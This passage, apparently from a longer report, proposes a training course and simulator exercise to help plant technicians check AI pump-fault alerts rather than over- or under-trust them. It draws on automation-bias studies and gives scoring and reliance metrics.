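In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial with physicians who had already received AI training. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compares physicians given wrong recommendations by a language model with a control group given error-free ones. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, the control group scored 84.9% and the group given wrong advice scored about 14 points lower. That group's first-choice diagnoses were 18.3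 points less accurate.

The newsletter's conclusion that automation bias "isn't an education problem" goes too far. All the physicians in the trial had received training, so the results show that trained people can still follow wrong advice, but not how much worse they would have done without the training. Finding that out would require randomly assigning people to different courses, comparing their results, and testing them again some months later.

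Plant checks also have an advantage over the setting of these studies, because a technician who doubts an alert can take a new measurement, whereas a radiologist who doubts the AI usually has to look at the same image again.

### Doubt without blanket rejection

Training can also make people reject a model that is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect AI advice at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public, but they were no more willing to accept correct advice. The cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, so the study cannot show what made them more careful.

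*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found that misleading AI advice reduced accuracy in an art task from 51% to 34%. People who did better under misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was correct (correlation −0.42), possibly because some of them resisted all advice.

If an instructor presents only cases where the model is wrong, trainees can get full marks by always disagreeing with it. At a plant, that habit would lead them to dismiss true alerts along with false ones. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites a similar effect in a trial by Lyons and colleagues, where a media-literacy lesson made US adults more sceptical of accurate cancer news as well as inaccurate news.

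### A syllabus

Course designers have already combined lectures with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then worked through a diagnostic exercise with a chatbot. The Berlin results suggest giving most of the time to the exercise. For a plant, the content could be as follows:

| Item | What the trainee should be able to do | Evidence for including it |
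|---|---|---|
| The model's inputs and blind spots | List the sensors it uses and name a fault they would not show | Weak: inference from how detectors work |
| Base rates | Say how many similar alerts out of 100 were real | Moderate for using counts, weak for an effect on behaviour |
| Choosing an independent reading | Name an error that could affect the model but not the reading | Moderate: probability theory and accident investigations |
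| Taking the reading correctly | Get nearly the same result twice at the marked point | Weak: inference from measurement error |
| Forming a view before seeing the diagnosis | Write down a likely cause and a reason | Moderate: experiments in other fields |
| Practice with false alerts, misses and wrong diagnoses | Deal with each kind without being told which it is | Fairly strong for a short-term effect, from small experiments with students |
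| Interpreting disagreement | Say what is still unknown and take the next reading | Weak: expert opinion and one accident |
| Objecting and stopping | Switch pumps despite a senior colleague's doubts | Weak: one accident |
| Manual operation | Diagnose and control the pump without the model | Moderate: one experiment with students |
| Refreshers | Repeat the exercise months later without a drop in score | Weak: inference |

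#### Knowing the model

Lessons on a model's blind spots should be specific, because a general warning had little effect in Berlin. Telling technicians "This model does not receive the pump's inlet pressure, so it may mistake fouling for bearing wear" gives them something to measure, unlike telling them "AI can make mistakes."

An instructor can teach base rates with 12 cards, each representing an alert from the pump model. Eleven are marked "healthy" on the back and one is marked "worn", which is close to the model's PPV of 8%. At the slow-failure pump's costs, ignoring all 12 alerts costs €200,000, and acting on all of them wastes €220,000 on needless stops. Checking all 12 costs €3,600, plus the cost of any mistakes in the checks. The exercise shows why it doesn't make sense to always trust the model or always dismiss it.

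Once trainees understand the count, the plant can show it beside each alert. A registry record reproduced by Syfrah describes a trial designed to test a similar display with physicians. The display gave the model's usual accuracy and used colours to show its confidence in each case.

#### Choosing and taking a reading

For each reading a trainee proposes, the instructor can ask, "What one thing would make both this reading and the model wrong?" A trainee who suggests rereading the bearing sensor on a tablet should quickly see that a faulty sensor would. The answer is harder to find for a handheld thermometer. Hot weather could warm the bearing and mislead both, so the trainee should suggest measuring the identical pump as well.

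Trainees need separate practice in taking the reading. The procedure's limit of 5.5 °C between two pumps assumes that repeated readings scatter by 2 °C. If a technician holds the thermometer at a different angle or place each time and the scatter doubles to 4 °C, two healthy pumps will differ by more than the limit about a third of the time. Trainees can measure a surface of known temperature ten times and calculate their own scatter. Anyone whose scatter is well above 2 °C needs more practice, a better instrument or a wider limit.

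#### A view before the diagnosis

Asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to earlier research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). The pump's alert could first show only the location and sensor trends, then reveal "probable wear" after the technician has entered a reading and a likely cause.

Deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion does not solve the whole problem. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people answer questions about meals for diabetes patients, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, people abandoned 94 of the 203 answers (46%) they had initially got right. The experiment had no group that saw the suggestion first, so it did not measure how much deciding first helped.

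The same experiment tested several ways of making people think harder about the AI's answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that two of them, showing AI-generated questions and asking users to state their own confidence, may have reduced performance by demanding too much effort, so one short written view is probably enough.

#### Different kinds of failure

Trainees should first handle false alerts, misses and wrong diagnoses separately, because practice with one seems to carry over poorly to the others. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, reports a process-control simulation in which wrong advice harmed accuracy much more than missing advice did, which is a reason to spend a good share of the training time on wrong diagnoses.

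Later sessions should mix the cases, because real alerts don't come with labels. *Verification Learning Theory* cites research in which mixing similar concepts helped students tell them apart.

The right proportions also depend on what staff already see at work. The example fleet produces about five false alerts a week, so its engineers get plenty of experience with those. The model misses a worn bearing only about once in 20 weeks. The engineers therefore need practice mainly with misses, wrong diagnoses and true alerts they might be tempted to dismiss. Where alerts are usually right, as at ByteDance, staff would need more practice with false ones.

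#### Disagreement, objections and stopping

Before trainees decide whether to believe the model or a reading that contradicts it, they should say whether the sensor, the pump or the diagnosis is in doubt and choose another reading that would settle the question. As at Marshall, it helps to decide before taking that reading which result would disprove the favoured explanation.

A medical paper, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends similar methods for clinicians: an independent first assessment, structured searches for contradictions, simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, and a pause when the AI conflicts with their bedside findings. These recommendations are expert opinion, but they fit the experiments fairly well.

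Knowing that something is wrong may not be enough, as the pipeline operator at Marshall found when more senior colleagues told him to continue. In training, an instructor can play a shift lead who phones with a plausible reason to keep the pump running. The trainee has to switch pumps anyway and explain the decision in one sentence, such as "the bearing is 11 degrees hotter than the one next to it, and I don't know why yet." The real shift leads should attend too, because permission to stop does little good if they don't know the trainee has it.

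Paperwork can also discourage objections. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Closing an alert as false should therefore take no more paperwork than ordering a repair, apart from entering the readings.

#### Working without the model

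In the first experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 56 students managed faults by hand, and most then worked with one of three aids before returning to manual work. Students whose aid had carried out the repairs did not improve at keeping the system stable by hand, while the others did. But all the groups kept improving at diagnosis, including those whose aid had given them the answer.

The model for the example pump only gives advice, so staff still do the physical work and should keep that skill. If a plant lets software change pump speeds or switch pumps by itself, operators need regular practice doing these tasks manually. Everyone should also work through some cases with the model turned off, because the company may need to suspend it after an update or a failure.

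#### Refreshers

The Berlin experiments do not show how often people need to repeat the training. A plant could start with a session every six months, then lengthen the interval if scores hold up or shorten it if they fall. It should also run a session whenever developers retrain the model or change its sensors, because what trainees learned about the model's blind spots may be out of date.

Old alerts from the plant make good refresher cases, provided someone recorded what the technician found. Instructors should replay them in a simulator, because inserting invented alerts into the live system could send someone to open a healthy pump or teach operators to suspect that a real alert is a test.

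### A simulator exercise for the pump

The following exercise uses the slow-failure pump and lasts about two hours. All the readings and points are invented. There are 12 cases in random order:

| Kind of case | Number | What the trainee can find | Right conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alert | 3 | Bearing at 52 °C, other pump at 41 °C, vibration 80% above the last healthy reading | Wear is likely, so switch pumps and plan a repair |
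| False alert | 3 | Both bearings at 41 °C, normal vibration and oil | The sensor is faulty, so recalibrate it |
| Wrong diagnosis | 2 | 52 °C and 41 °C, normal vibration, oil below the mark | The pump is abnormal but wear is not shown, so switch pumps and investigate the oil |
| Miss | 2 | No alert, but vibration is 80% above the last healthy reading | The pump is abnormal, so switch pumps |
| Healthy pump without an alert | 2 | Everything is normal | Leave it running |

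The eight cases with alerts all begin with the same screen. The installed sensor reads 52 °C, the model expects 41 °C, and no alarm has sounded. Nobody can tell the cases apart without asking for a field reading. The simulator adds a scatter of 2 °C to each temperature, so trainees have to use the procedure's limits rather than recognise the numbers.

Each case then runs in this order:

1. The trainee sees the sensor trends and whether there is an alert, but no diagnosis.
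2. The trainee asks for readings, naming the instrument, the place and the pump's load. A request to reread the installed sensor gives 52 °C again.
3. The trainee writes down the readings and a likely cause.
4. The model's diagnosis appears, if there is one, and the trainee decides what to do.
5. The screen goes blank, and the trainee says from memory which reading mattered most and what it was.

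The last step copies the Berlin researchers' questions and should identify trainees who look at information without taking it in. Throughout the exercise, trainees also record the water level in another tank every minute. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have to divide their attention among several tasks, so an exercise without a second task might make everyone look careful.

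#### The score

A right conclusion earns one point if the trainee took an independent reading that supports it. A right conclusion without such a reading earns nothing, because it was a guess. A wrong conclusion loses a point, whether the trainee accepted a wrong diagnosis or rejected a true alert. Five ways of working would give these totals:

| What the trainee does | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|
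| Accepts whatever the model says, without checking | −7 |
| Rejects every alert without checking and leaves the other pumps alone | −7 |
| Takes all the readings but always follows the model | −2 |
| Checks every alert properly but ignores pumps without one | 6 |
| Takes readings in every case and uses them | 12 |

An exercise with equal numbers of true and false alerts can give both kinds of mistake the same penalty, so that accepting every alert scores as badly as rejecting every alert. That balance suits this pump because ignoring every alert in the plant costs about as much as acting on every alert. Dismissing a true alert costs more than acting on a false one, but true alerts are rare enough to nearly offset the difference.

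For the fast-failure pump, ignoring an alert costs about nine times as much on average as acting on it, so a trainee who rejects a true alert should lose nine points. The right response is to stop the pump before taking any reading. Trainees who practise only on the slow-failure pump could learn to check first even when checking takes too long, so the course should include both pumps.

The instructor should also tell trainees that, among alerts with a right or wrong verdict on the sensor, the half that are true is a proportion chosen only for practice. A later session can use 24 short alert cases, two of them true, to see whether people keep checking carefully when most checks find nothing.

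### Judging the results

A total score can hide opposite weaknesses, so instructors should also calculate two rates from *Adjust for Trust* (2025). Both use only the cases in which the person's first view differed from the AI's:

Over-reliance = cases where the person switched to a wrong AI answer / cases where the AI was wrong

Under-reliance = cases where the person did not switch to a right AI answer / cases where the AI was right

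The figures from Chen and colleagues show why both are necessary. People gave up many right answers when the AI was wrong, but when it was right, they still ended with a wrong answer in 281 (58%) of the 481 cases they had initially got wrong. The same group therefore trusted the AI too much in some cases and too little in others, and a general lesson in scepticism would have helped only with the excess trust.

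Suppose a trainee completes five sessions of the pump exercise, with different readings each time. The diagnosis is wrong in 25 alert cases, and the trainee's first view differs from it in 20. If the trainee switches to the wrong diagnosis in three of those 20, over-reliance is 15%. The diagnosis is right in another 15 cases, and the trainee's first view differs from it in five. If the trainee keeps the wrong view in three of those five, under-reliance is 60%. This trainee resists bad advice quite well but needs more practice with true alerts, though the instructor should treat the 60% with caution because it is based on only five cases.

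One session is too short to certify anyone. A trainee who follows one false alert in five has a 51% chance (0.8³) of rejecting all three false alerts in a session. Reducing the chance of a perfect record below 5% takes 14 false alerts, which requires five sessions of three. The sessions could be spread over the first year so that the later ones also serve as refreshers.

Instructors should give a version of the exercise before the course as well, because some people will already check carefully. If the company trains its staff in two groups a few months apart and chooses the groups at random, it can test both just before the second group starts. The difference between the groups' results would show whether the first group's training had lasted. With ten people in each group, only a large effect would be detectable, but several plants using the same exercise could combine their results.
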